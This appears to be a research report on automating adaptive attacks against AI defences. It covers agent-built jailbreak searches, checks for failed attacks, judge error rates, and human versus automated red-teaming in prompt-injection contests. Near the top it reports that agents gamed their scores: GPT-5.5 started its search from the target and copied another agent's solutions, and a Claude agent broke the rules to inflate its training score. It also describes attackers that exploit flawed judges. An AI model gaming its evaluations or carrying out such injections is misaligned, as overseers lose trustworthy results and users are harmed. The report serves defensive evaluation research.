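To build the winning method, the agent first merged two published methods and tuned the result to a loss of 0.54. It then merged that result with a variant of one of the two methods and tried 46 further versions that changed only the settings, ending at 0.12. *Claudini* says that most of the progress came from recombination and tuning. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search moving again. Opus and another model, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at practically the same algorithm, which the researchers think may be a local optimum.

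People also had to intervene when the agents cheated. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could start the search from the target itself, because the attack string was longer than the ten-token target. This gave a very low loss without improving the search, and the resulting method did worse than the tuned earlier methods on Meta-SecAlign. The researchers told the agent to stop using the trick. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked up the solutions of a Claude agent working on the same machines and began to copy them, so the researchers stopped the run and went back to an earlier point.

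Claude also cheated in one long run. After it stopped finding real improvements, it began using longer attack strings than the rules allowed, picking lucky random seeds, and starting each search from the previous winner. The reported training loss dropped from about 1.2 to 0.03. These tricks didn't help on new targets, so testers can catch them by trying the attack there, but can't trust an agent that reports only its training score.

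### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues claimed in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is false if it means that a program can never design an attack for a particular defence, because agents have done so for a third or more of the real defences in *AutoAdvExBench*. The evidence so far is consistent with their stronger prediction that no tool would be able to evaluate a defence comprehensively, since the same agents failed on most of the real defences, including several that experts had broken completely.

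*Claudini* is less relevant to the claim than it may seem. It describes its loop as an automated form of adaptive attack, but the agents whose methods broke Meta-SecAlign had never read how Meta-SecAlign works. They had developed a better general-purpose search on unrelated models. This shows that agents can improve the tools that experts use, but not that they can work out what is wrong with an unfamiliar defence.

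The agents mostly recombined known methods, but this is a weak objection because the experts did too. What the experts added was finding out why an attack was failing, as with k-winners-take-all. Claudini's agents had little chance to do this because each of their experiments was a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher would stop partway to look at what was going wrong. The researchers suspect that this limited their agents' originality and regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

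Both studies therefore leave open whether current agents can diagnose a failing attack. The best evidence that they can't comes from models of early 2025. Settling this would require a new test that uses defences published too recently for the agents to have seen any attack on them, and that gives the agents time to probe and plot as an expert does.

### Agents as a minimum bar

*Claudini* proposes that designers of a new defence should have to show that it withstands this kind of search, as the minimum requirement for a credible claim of robustness.

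The second part is hard to dispute, because a working attack disproves a claim of robustness no matter who or what found it. The test is also affordable. The agents ran on subscriptions costing \$20 to \$200, with five A100 processors each. A GPT-5.5 run took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments would take about 32 hours, or 158 processor-hours. At \$1.50 per processor-hour, the computing would cost about \$240, the same as four hours of work by a tester paid \$60 an hour. The test would be a clear improvement for designers who would otherwise rely on saved attacks.

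A pass would be much harder to interpret. With the same task and library, the best training loss was 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.28 for Kimi K2.6, 1.06 for GPT-5.5 and 1.89 for GLM-5.1, which did worse than Optuna. A designer could therefore pass by choosing a weak agent, possibly without realising it. A useful rule would have to specify the model, library, number of experiments and computing budget, and somebody would have to update it as agents improve.

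*APEX* (October 2026), a defence paper, shows how a weak test can arise in good faith. Its researchers tried an automated adaptive attack called AutoDojo with one language model and found that it did little better than the original attacks. They rightly left it out of their reported stress tests because it put too little pressure on the defence, and they note that a broader evaluation would need stronger attacks. But under a minimum-bar rule, another team could have reported the same result as a pass.

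Claudini's methods also need white-box access, because they calculate gradients through the target model. Designers can use them to test their own defence, but most outside testers of commercial products cannot. Other researchers have built loops that may suit such products better. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent rewrites attack programs and a panel of judge models scores the results. Its experiments used GPT-4.1, whose parameters are not public, as a development target. An agent free to rewrite the whole program did better than one limited to a library of methods, which did better than one that could only adjust settings. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies a similar loop to the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and holds back some test cases for the final evaluation.

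Without gradients or correct labels, the agent needs some other score to improve. In *AutoAdvExBench* the score is the classifier's accuracy, and in *Claudini* it is the probability of an exact output. Both are fairly unambiguous measures. For a jailbreak, the score has to come from a judge, and an agent that exploited the flaws in Claudini's scoring could presumably exploit a judge's mistakes too.

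The proposed bar would also cover only one family of attacks. Claudini's agents all searched for strings of tokens. A defence can stop those attacks and still fail against an attacker who writes ordinary sentences, as Google found with Gemini 2.5. A minimum bar for language models would need at least one attacker of each kind.

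## How automated tests go wrong, and how to check them

Even a tester who runs every kind of attacker can measure the wrong success rate. An attack may fail because it is faulty, which makes a poor defence look strong. The judge may also misclassify the result of an attack that ran properly, which can push the measured success rate up or down. Experts catch many of these errors by examining tests closely, and researchers have automated some of that checking.

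### Six signs of a failing attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) categorized the ways gradient attacks on classifiers fail and wrote a program that checks for each one.

| Indicator | What the program looks for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Substitute a simple function for the step that blocks the gradient |
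| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, when the picture moves by a tiny random amount | Average over many random shifts |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial input but returned a later picture that isn't one | Return the best picture found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Take more steps, or larger ones |
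| Transfer failure | The attack fools the simplified copy it ran on, but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence with a suitable loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Change the loss |

To detect incomplete optimisation, the program tracks the best loss so far and calculates what share of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the loss improved by 4.0 over the whole run and 0.4 of that came in the last ten steps, the share is 10%. This is above the 1% threshold for a warning, so the tester should run the attack for longer.

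Silent success is a programming error in which an attack succeeds but is recorded as a failure. For example, projected gradient descent may find a picture that fools the classifier at step 30, then move to one that is classified correctly by step 40. If the program returns only the last picture, the tester records that the classifier withstood the attack. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks.

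The last indicator automates a check that Tramèr and colleagues made by hand, when they noticed that a defence seemed to survive changes large enough to turn any picture grey.

The program computes the first two indicators on ten pictures before the attack starts, because a useless gradient would waste the run. After the attack, it checks the next three. The tester then applies the remedies and repeats the attack on the affected pictures. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators shows a problem, the tester tries it without a limit. Much of this can run automatically, but Pintor and colleagues say that finding a suitable new loss, the remedy for the last two failures, is hard to automate.

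They tried the program on the original tests of seven defences, and at least one indicator fired on every one. The original attacks had left the defences with between 32% and 95% accuracy, which the repaired attacks cut to between 0% and 9%. The 9% was for k-winners-take-all, where two indicators still fired on some pictures. They correctly indicated that the attack was still too weak, since Tramèr and colleagues had cut such a network's accuracy to 0.16% by averaging ten times as many gradients.

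The score of seven out of seven is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers picked defences whose tests they mostly knew to be wrong, and earlier work on some of these defences had supplied several of the failure types. No indicator fired on the two sound evaluations they also checked, but two is too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if half of all sound evaluations set off a false alarm, there would be a one-in-four chance of seeing none in two.

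The program also flagged five networks from RobustBench, because the unlimited attack failed on two to five of the ten pictures tried. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. That may be too strong, because several differently designed attack suites agree on such networks to within a few tenths of a point. An alarm shows that something is wrong with an attack, but not how much fixing it would change the robustness estimate.

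The indicators are most useful when even a good standard attack fails. Against defensive distillation, a defence that makes the classifier extremely confident, the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD left accuracy at 99%, while the DLR version reduced it to 0%. Against a defence built from detectors, the cross-entropy version reduced accuracy to 3%, while the DLR version left it at 68%. The indicators flagged the failed version in both cases, but a tester who ran both versions would have found the weakness anyway. Against k-winners-take-all, however, neither version reduced accuracy below 28%, and the indicators were the only sign that a better attack existed.

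RobustBench has since added a simpler warning. It marks an evaluation as possibly flawed if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduces accuracy more than the gradient attacks do. This check takes more computing than the indicators, and it misses any case where both kinds of attack fail.

### Planting an adversarial input

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the defended network so that an adversarial input certainly exists, and see whether the attack finds one. For each test picture, the procedure is as follows:

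1. Draw random variations of the picture, some well inside the permitted limit and some exactly at it.
2. Run them all through the network up to its last layer, and keep the numbers that come out.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. Skip the picture if the new layer makes any mistakes.
4. Run the original attack on the network with its new last layer, starting from the original picture.

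Every variation at the limit is now an adversarial input, because the attacker is allowed to use it and it gets a different label from the original. The rest of the network is unchanged, so whatever hampers the attack on the real defence should also hamper it here. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures.

The test can be too easy if the variations at the limit fill most of the permitted set, because an attack could then pass by luck. To check for this, the researchers also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. The test can also be too hard, since a planted input may be more difficult to find than a natural one. They suggest starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack passes. A pass at that point is uninformative if random guessing does almost as well.

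Results on one defence show that the test can separate strong attacks from weak ones. The defence kept 32.32% accuracy against its designers' attack, 8.16% against Auto-PGD, and 0.71% against FAB, another part of AutoAttack. As the researchers made the test harder, the first two attacks found the planted input less often, while FAB still found it every time.

A defence that detects and rejects suspicious pictures needs two tests. In the first, the planted input must get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this test if the detector rarely reacts to the altered problem. The second test therefore requires the attack to find an input that the detector rejects. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

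Zimmermann and colleagues applied this to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, all of them too weak, and the test caught eleven. Nobody had yet broken two of those eleven, which makes them the best evidence that the method works without hindsight:

- One defence had a reported accuracy of 60.15% under attack. The attack found the planted input only 4% of the time, so the researchers read the code. Some of the network's internal statistics, which should have been fixed, kept changing during the attack. They froze these and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The repaired attack scored 100% on the test and cut the defence's accuracy to 1%.
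- The other defence used a detector and claimed 99%. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two tests because it paid no attention to the detector. An attack aimed at both parts scored 99% and brought the defence below 12%.

The two misses had different causes. In one evaluation, the attack started from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted problem can't expose this mistake, because the altered classifier labels every original picture correctly. In the other evaluation, the test was too easy, and random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

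Four of the improved attacks that later broke these defences also failed the test. They refuted the designers' claims but were probably not the strongest attacks possible, so even the corrected accuracies may be too high.

The planted test works for any kind of attack, with or without gradients, but the indicators show more about what went wrong. Passing either one only removes a reason for doubt, since an attack may pass every check and still miss something. The planted test as described needs a network with an ordinary last layer, so the designer of a more unusual defence would have to build another version.

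Neither study covers language models, but a rough equivalent for them would be to run an automated attacker on a system with a weakness that people have already found. If the attacker misses it, its failure to break a new system is poor evidence of robustness.

### How a judge's errors change the result

An attack on a language model can work perfectly and still give a wrong success rate, because a judge has to decide what counts as success. Let $p$ be the true success rate. The judge detects a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly flags a share $q$ of the failures. Out of $n$ attempts, $pn$ succeed and the judge flags $tpn$ of them. The other $(1-p)n$ fail and the judge flags $q(1-p)n$ of those. Dividing by $n$ gives

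$$\text{observed success rate} = tp + q(1-p)$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge flags 90% of the successes but also wrongly flags 5% of the failures. It flags 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. The measured success rate is then 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and nearly three quarters of the flagged attempts are failures.

A given judge becomes less useful as defences improve. With a better judge, whose $t$ is 90% and $q$ is 1%, 91% of positive verdicts are correct if 10% of attacks succeed. That share drops to about 48% if 1% succeed, and to 8% if 0.1% succeed. The observed success rate also can't fall below about 1%, however robust the system is. A developer who wants to show that only one attack in a thousand succeeds needs a judge with a false-alarm rate well below 0.1%.

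If $t$ and $q$ are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

$$p=\frac{\text{observed rate}-q}{t-q}$$

This works badly when $t$ and $q$ are close together. With $t$ at 55% and $q$ at 45%, the observed rate lies between 45% and 55% whatever the true rate is, so an error of one point in the observed rate moves the estimate of $p$ by ten points.

A judge's overall accuracy isn't enough to correct the observed attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which half of attacks succeed, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The observed success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of successful attacks on the first system and 90% on the second, with false-alarm rates of 16% and 30%. The second system looks easier to attack only because the judge flags more of its outputs.

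Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. Attack methods can also cause such errors. A string of meaningless tokens may confuse the target into producing nonsense, and some judges count nonsense as a success. One judge flagged answers containing only an end-of-text marker.

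### Retries

Automated attackers can try thousands of times, and testers often count a forbidden request as broken if the judge flags any one of the answers. Every retry gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If an attack never works and each failure has an independent chance $q$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that comes to 63% after 100 tries.

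| False-alarm rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep false successes rare, the judge's false-alarm rate has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of tries. With 10,000 tries, keeping the chance of a false success to 10% would require a judge that is wrong less than once in 100,000 verdicts, and few testers could show that their judge is that accurate.

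The table assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge misreads every answer to a few requests and no others, retries make no difference. Real judges probably fall in between, so the table shows how large the problem could be and doesn't predict its size in a given test.

### How often judges are wrong

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones on a fixed set of examples, and agreement is usually high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result on outputs from real attacks. Its researchers ran five attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. They kept the answers that StrongREJECT, a judge published in 2024, had flagged as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

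People agreed with StrongREJECT on only 1,437 answers, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and its remark that low ratings were the most common indicate 22%.) The human standard was lenient, since an answer could count as harmful if the model was clearly trying to comply, even when the instructions would not have worked.

The researchers then tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers. Most of the results were close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to undisguised requests and 58% on another's. Changing the score at which a judge calls an answer harmful did not help much, because the scores barely separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

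The sample included only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so it left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. These figures therefore don't mean that judges get half of all verdicts wrong. The 22% also applies to only one judge on one collection of attacks. People labelled none of the answers that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, so the study can't show how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed.

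*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) did measure misses, on a smaller and more ordinary sample of 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. Four judges were 70% to 93% accurate. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles, and separately added harmless text before and after each one.

| Judge | False alarms, original answers | Misses, original answers | Misses, rewritten as a story | Misses, harmless text added |
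|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

Each example changes a rate by two percentage points here, so only the small differences could be due to chance. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers, but it classified every harmful answer as safe once harmless text surrounded the answer. HarmBench's judge withstood that change, but the share of harmful answers it missed rose from 12% to 94% when the researchers appended a long enough harmless passage.

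Rewriting answers as stories matters most for ordinary testing, because nobody designed it to fool a judge. Many jailbreaks involve a request for fiction, so they tend to produce answers in the style that these judges classify least accurately. A model could then look robust against such jailbreaks because the judge misses its failures.

Using several judges helps less than one might hope, because they can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous about the answers to some requests and still wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that all the other judges had misjudged. If the judges' errors were independent, it would have stayed at 54%.

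The researchers also looked for requests whose answers are easier to judge, and released the best 41 as a separate benchmark. Using only these raised average accuracy to 70%. This makes the measurement steadier, but three in ten verdicts are still wrong. The selection also favours obvious harms, so a developer who tested only on these requests would learn little about subtle harms such as propaganda.

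### Attacks that exploit the scorer

The judge errors described so far are accidental. An automated attacker searches for whatever raises its score, so it will also find judge errors that raise the score when the attack has failed.

Nasr and colleagues saw this while training an attacker against StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore planted instructions. The attacker had to make the model print a target phrase, and its score depended on the probability the model gave that phrase. The attacker could choose both the phrase and the text around it, and it quickly learned to repeat one string many times. Language models have a well-known tendency to continue a repetition, so the phrase became very probable and the score went up, but the higher score didn't show whether the defence worked.

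Nasr and colleagues faced the same risk when they attacked two jailbreak defences, because the reward included the verdict of HarmBench's judge. An attacker trained that way is rewarded for fooling the judge as well as for breaking the model. They point out that such judges are machine-learning models and can be attacked like any other, so they read all their successful attacks by hand. They recommend designing scores that closely match real success, and monitoring the attacker's behaviour as well as its score.

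An attacker can exploit a judge's mistakes through selection alone, without training. Suppose a program generates 1,000 attacks, none of which works, and the judge mistakenly marks five as successful. The program keeps those five and discards the rest, so every attack in its report is a false success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack called Best-of-N similarly makes small random changes to a request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the answer a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

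They also followed several attacks from start to finish. People did not find the answers consistently more harmful as the attacks went on, so at least some of the effort of optimising an attack may be wasted.

Testers can use one judge to guide the search and another to give the final verdict. This stops an attacker from exploiting one judge's peculiarities, but it can't remove errors that the judges share. For prompt injection, testers can often avoid these errors by checking what the agent did, though people still had to correct mistakes made by the automatic check in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

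### Text that no longer means the same

A verdict can also be wrong because the attack changed the input's correct label. The small changes allowed in image attacks leave that label the same, but attacks on text classifiers usually swap words, which can change it.

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and an attack changes "I was bored for most of the film" to "I was absorbed for most of the film". The classifier changes its answer from negative to positive, and is right both times. A program that compares the new answer with the original label still counts this as a successful attack. If 30 of 100 reported successes are of this kind, only 70 are real, and the classifier is more robust than the test suggests.

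A program can reject a word swap if it rates the two words as too different in meaning. But words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences, so a measure based on how people use words may rate them as similar. A stricter limit removes more bad swaps, but also some valid attacks. Somebody still has to read examples to decide where to set the limit.

The surest check is to give the altered text to people who haven't seen the original label and ask them to label it. If most of them choose the original label, the alteration was fair. If they disagree, the text has become ambiguous and the tester should leave it out. Eiras and colleagues did this for the answers they had rewritten, and the new labels matched the original ones on 99% to 100% of the answers in each style. Without that check, someone could have argued that turning an answer into a story made it harmless and that the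 judges were right to pass it.

An attacker who keeps rewording a forbidden request to jailbreak a model may end up with a harmless request, which the model is right to answer. The judge should therefore compare the answer with the original request, not the reworded one. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human raters saw the original request for every attack.

The request itself may also have been harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that its creators had written to break AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate even if the judge makes no mistakes.

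### Auditing a sample of verdicts

A large automated test produces too many answers for people to read them all, but they can estimate how often the judge is wrong from a sample. The tester randomly selects some answers that the judge flagged and some that it passed. People then label both sets without seeing the judge's verdicts.

Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 attempts, for a reported success rate of 5%.

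- People read 200 of the flagged answers and find that 120, or 60%, are real successes. That suggests 300 real successes among the 500.
- They read 300 of the 9,500 answers that the judge passed and find 3 real successes, or 1%. That suggests another 95.

The corrected total is 395, or just under 4%. The judge detected about 76% of the real successes and flagged about 2% of the failures.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the answers the judge passed. Three successes in a sample of 300 are compatible with a true share of about 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 20 and 275 missed successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* skipped these answers because nearly all are plain refusals, and reading them would have used up the budget. It corrected success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged answers that were real successes. In this example, that gives 3%, which removes the false alarms but leaves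 out the 95 successes the judge missed. Auditors can reduce the cost by reading more of the passed answers that the judge scored as nearly harmful, as long as they give those answers less weight in the estimate.

If reading an answer costs $5, this audit of 500 answers costs $2,500, while reading all 10,000 would cost $50,000. The saving shrinks quickly if the judge's errors depend on the system and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. Four systems and five attacks make 20 combinations, and 500 labels for each combination would cost $50,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has at least 105 labels for each combination, which is enough to estimate a share near 50% to within about ten percentage points.

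For attacks with many retries, the tester has to audit each request as a whole. If 22% of flagged answers are real successes, a request with one flagged answer has a 22% chance that the attack worked. With ten flagged answers, the chance that at least one is real rises to $1-0.78^{10}$, or about 92%, if the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. A person can then read all ten to check whether the attack worked, since one real success is enough.

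Human labels contain errors too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the people hired to label 4,272 of the answers first had to pass a short quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with the labels on 95% of the answers. That accuracy is enough to identify a judge that is wrong most of the time, but not to check one whose false-alarm rate is supposed to be 1%, because the people would make more mistakes than the judge. For such a judge, a second person has to review every case where the first person and the judge disagree, and for technical subjects the second person has to be a specialist.

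This kind of audit cuts grading from thousands of hours to a few dozen, but the remaining work is harder to automate. A person has to write down what counts as a success before labelling starts, decide the borderline cases, and read the highest-scoring attacks, because those are the most likely to have exploited the judge. When an attack fails one of the checks, a person will often have to find out why, as the team that discovered the unfrozen statistics did by reading the code.

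## Human and automated testers compared

How much human testing to replace depends partly on whether people or programs find more failures, and several studies compare their success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison requires both rates to estimate comparable quantities and the test to measure each quantity validly. An unreliable judge violates the second condition, but studies comparing people with programs have more trouble meeting the first.

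### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to illustrate the problem. If 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, the new treatment may be better. But nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.

One published jailbreak study compared two automated methods but gave them different numbers of tries. It reported that its own method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of tokens. Generation Exploitation leaves a forbidden request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The researchers generated 392 answers per request with this method (eight at each of 49 settings) and had a program pick the most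 harmful-looking one for the judge. For GCG they generated one answer per request. A request that draws a harmful answer only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap may come from the number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for the best of 49 tries rose as the settings became more random, while the rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. This can happen because the average chance of success can stay the same while the chances for individual requests change. If 20 of 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% with either one try per request or 49. If each of the 100 requests works a fifth of the time, one try still gives 20%, but practically all of them succeed at least once in 49 tries. In the experiment,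 more random settings had moved many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one.

The average success rate for one try isn't enough to work out how often at least one of many tries will succeed. Repeated tries can also make an attack method look more skillful than it is. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each forbidden request 50 times at a very random setting, and at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of requests. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two tests used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, a program that makes thousands of attempts has to beat simple repetition before anyone can credit it with finding better attacks than people do.

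### Many people against one search

Nasr and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, because their contestants and their evolutionary search attacked the same 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a language model and a defence. The contestants broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69%) within its limit of 800 queries.

The contestants' 100% counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, and up to about 500 people tried each one. The search's 69% comes from a single run per scenario, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If 100 people each have an independent 3% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%.

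Running the search several times would have made the comparison fairer, but the published figures don't show how much the result would have changed. Three runs would break about 97% of the scenarios if each run had an independent 69% chance on every scenario, but more runs would add nothing if the search always broke the same 20 scenarios and never the other nine. Single runs varied a lot, so more runs would probably have helped.

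They also compared the search with individuals, though only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, or about 22, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. The best person's lead of two scenarios out of 29 is too small to show which is better. If a fair coin decided who broke each scenario that only one of them broke, the gap would be at least two at least half the time, however many scenarios both broke. Picking the best of three people after seeing their results also favors the human side a little.

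Other differences favoured the search. Contestants scored points only if the agent also finished the user's own task, and they lost points for long attacks, so they were pursuing a harder goal than the one the comparison measured. They also didn't know whether a defence was present. Despite this, the crowd needed fewer queries than the search to reach a given success rate. But a query takes a program a few seconds and a person perhaps several minutes, so Nasr and colleagues warn against reading much into query counts either.

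The contest also shows why the share of successful submissions is a poor basis for comparing people with programs. For each of five defences, contestants attacked the same task with the defence on and off. These are the shares of submissions that succeeded against one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defence | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters around the trusted text | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| PromptGuard filter | 9.3% | 23.8% |
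| Protect AI filter | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| MELON | 2.7% | 0.3% |

Three of the five defences appear to have made the model easier to attack. Across all the models, attacks succeeded more often with the defence on in 17 of 30 comparisons. A filter that blocks some inputs is unlikely to help an attacker. More plausibly, different people attacked the two versions, or they had learned more by the time they reached the second. An automated attacker's success rate doesn't depend on which people took part, so it can't sensibly be compared with these figures.

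### People who chose to automate

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 days of activity on a different platform, Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Its language-model challenges ask the player to get a model to do something it shouldn't, such as reveal a secret string. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts at it, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

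Each case is one user working on one challenge, which is a better unit than a single attempt. The automated group includes 347 cases, and in 187 of these the user also worked by hand. The mixed cases had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for the 160 fully automated ones. Even in the fully automated cases, somebody had to decide what the program would try, so the study compares people who used a script with people who didn't and provides little evidence about programs that work alone.

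Automated sessions also contained far more attempts than manual ones, averaging 472.5 compared with 8.0. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a session of 8 attempts would have an 8% chance of at least one success and a session of 472 would have a 99% chance, even though the attacks were equally good.

The way the researchers sorted the sessions makes this worse. They had no record of who used a script, so they first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and most sessions with 10 or fewer as manual, then sorted the less obvious cases with a statistical classifier and two language models. A visitor who typed three prompts and lost interest therefore counts as a failure of the manual method. The platform recorded the time and result of each attempt, so the researchers could separate the effect of method from that of persistence by comparing users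 after the same number of attempts.

Users also chose whether to automate. Those who can write a script probably know more about security, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation, but people also tend to automate when a challenge is hard, which would hide some of the benefit. The mix of challenges can't explain the whole gap, because automated users had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. But many of these comparisons involve only a handful of people. The hardest challenge drew 55,201 attempts, and only 14 people solved it. By the percentages that Mulla and colleagues give, only about one of those 14 had used automation.

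Manual solvers were often faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues point out that this also reflects people's choices, because hardly anyone writes a program for a puzzle that takes two minutes by hand. Two of their examples show what each approach did well. One automated session got a chatbot to reveal the contents of a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, after trying hundreds of small variations on the same query. In another challenge, a person obtained the secret in 12 attempts by presenting it as the answer to a riddle.

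All seven authors work for Dreadnode, which built and runs Crucible, the platform the study analyzes. The company may benefit if readers conclude that they should automate their testing. The study does disclose most of the biases described here, and its advice is modest. It recommends that people find a promising line of attack and then use software to try the variations.

### GPT-Red against contestants

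OpenAI has reported the widest gap. By its own measurement, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people did so in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on the scenarios, which came from OpenAI's internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest run by Gray Swan.

In that contest, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). They could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which harmful action the agent had to take, but they could plant text in only one place and got only one turn. In nearly every scenario, the agent also had to hide the attack from the user, for instance by saying it had posted a favourable review after posting a hostile one. Participants could try an attack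 and read the response as often as they liked before asking for a verdict.

Participants chose freely among the models, whose names the organisers had hidden. The organisers added GPT-5.1 only for the last of the contest's three waves, and it received the fewest attempts, fewer than 9,000. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

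OpenAI's figure of 13% doesn't fit these results if it means the share of scenarios that anybody broke. Dziemian and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest broken scenarios, 13 of 37 (35%). They also list 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in a collection that includes at most nine per scenario, so people must have broken at least 13 scenarios on that model.

The 13% must therefore measure something else. OpenAI may have used a subset of the scenarios, or rerun the contestants' attacks on its own copy. Rerunning would lower the figure, because Dziemian and colleagues found that a successful attack often failed the second time on the same model. The contest's success rate also depends heavily on the denominator: across all models, people succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of the submissions they sent for judging. The second figure also rounds to 13%, but this may be a coincidence.

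GPT-Red and the human contestants clearly had different resources. GPT-Red came out of one of OpenAI's largest training runs and had practised on the company's models, while the contestants shared a prize fund of \$40,000 and didn't know which model they were attacking. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts, hours or dollars either side had, or whether GPT-Red's attacks had to stay hidden from the user. GPT-Red may well be the stronger attacker on these scenarios, and breaking 84% of them is impressive in itself, but the size of its lead over the contestants is unknown.

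The contest also casts some doubt on how much GPT-Red's attacks differed from people's. Contestants imitated a model's private reasoning in about 13,900 attempts, an attack that OpenAI credits to an early version of GPT-Red. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. Neither source shows who used it first. One of GPT-Red's creators told MIT Technology Review that, compared with a person, the model is very good at "finding exactly what will work". That is consistent with the model's main advantage being its ability to refine ideas that people can also have.

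### The capability gap

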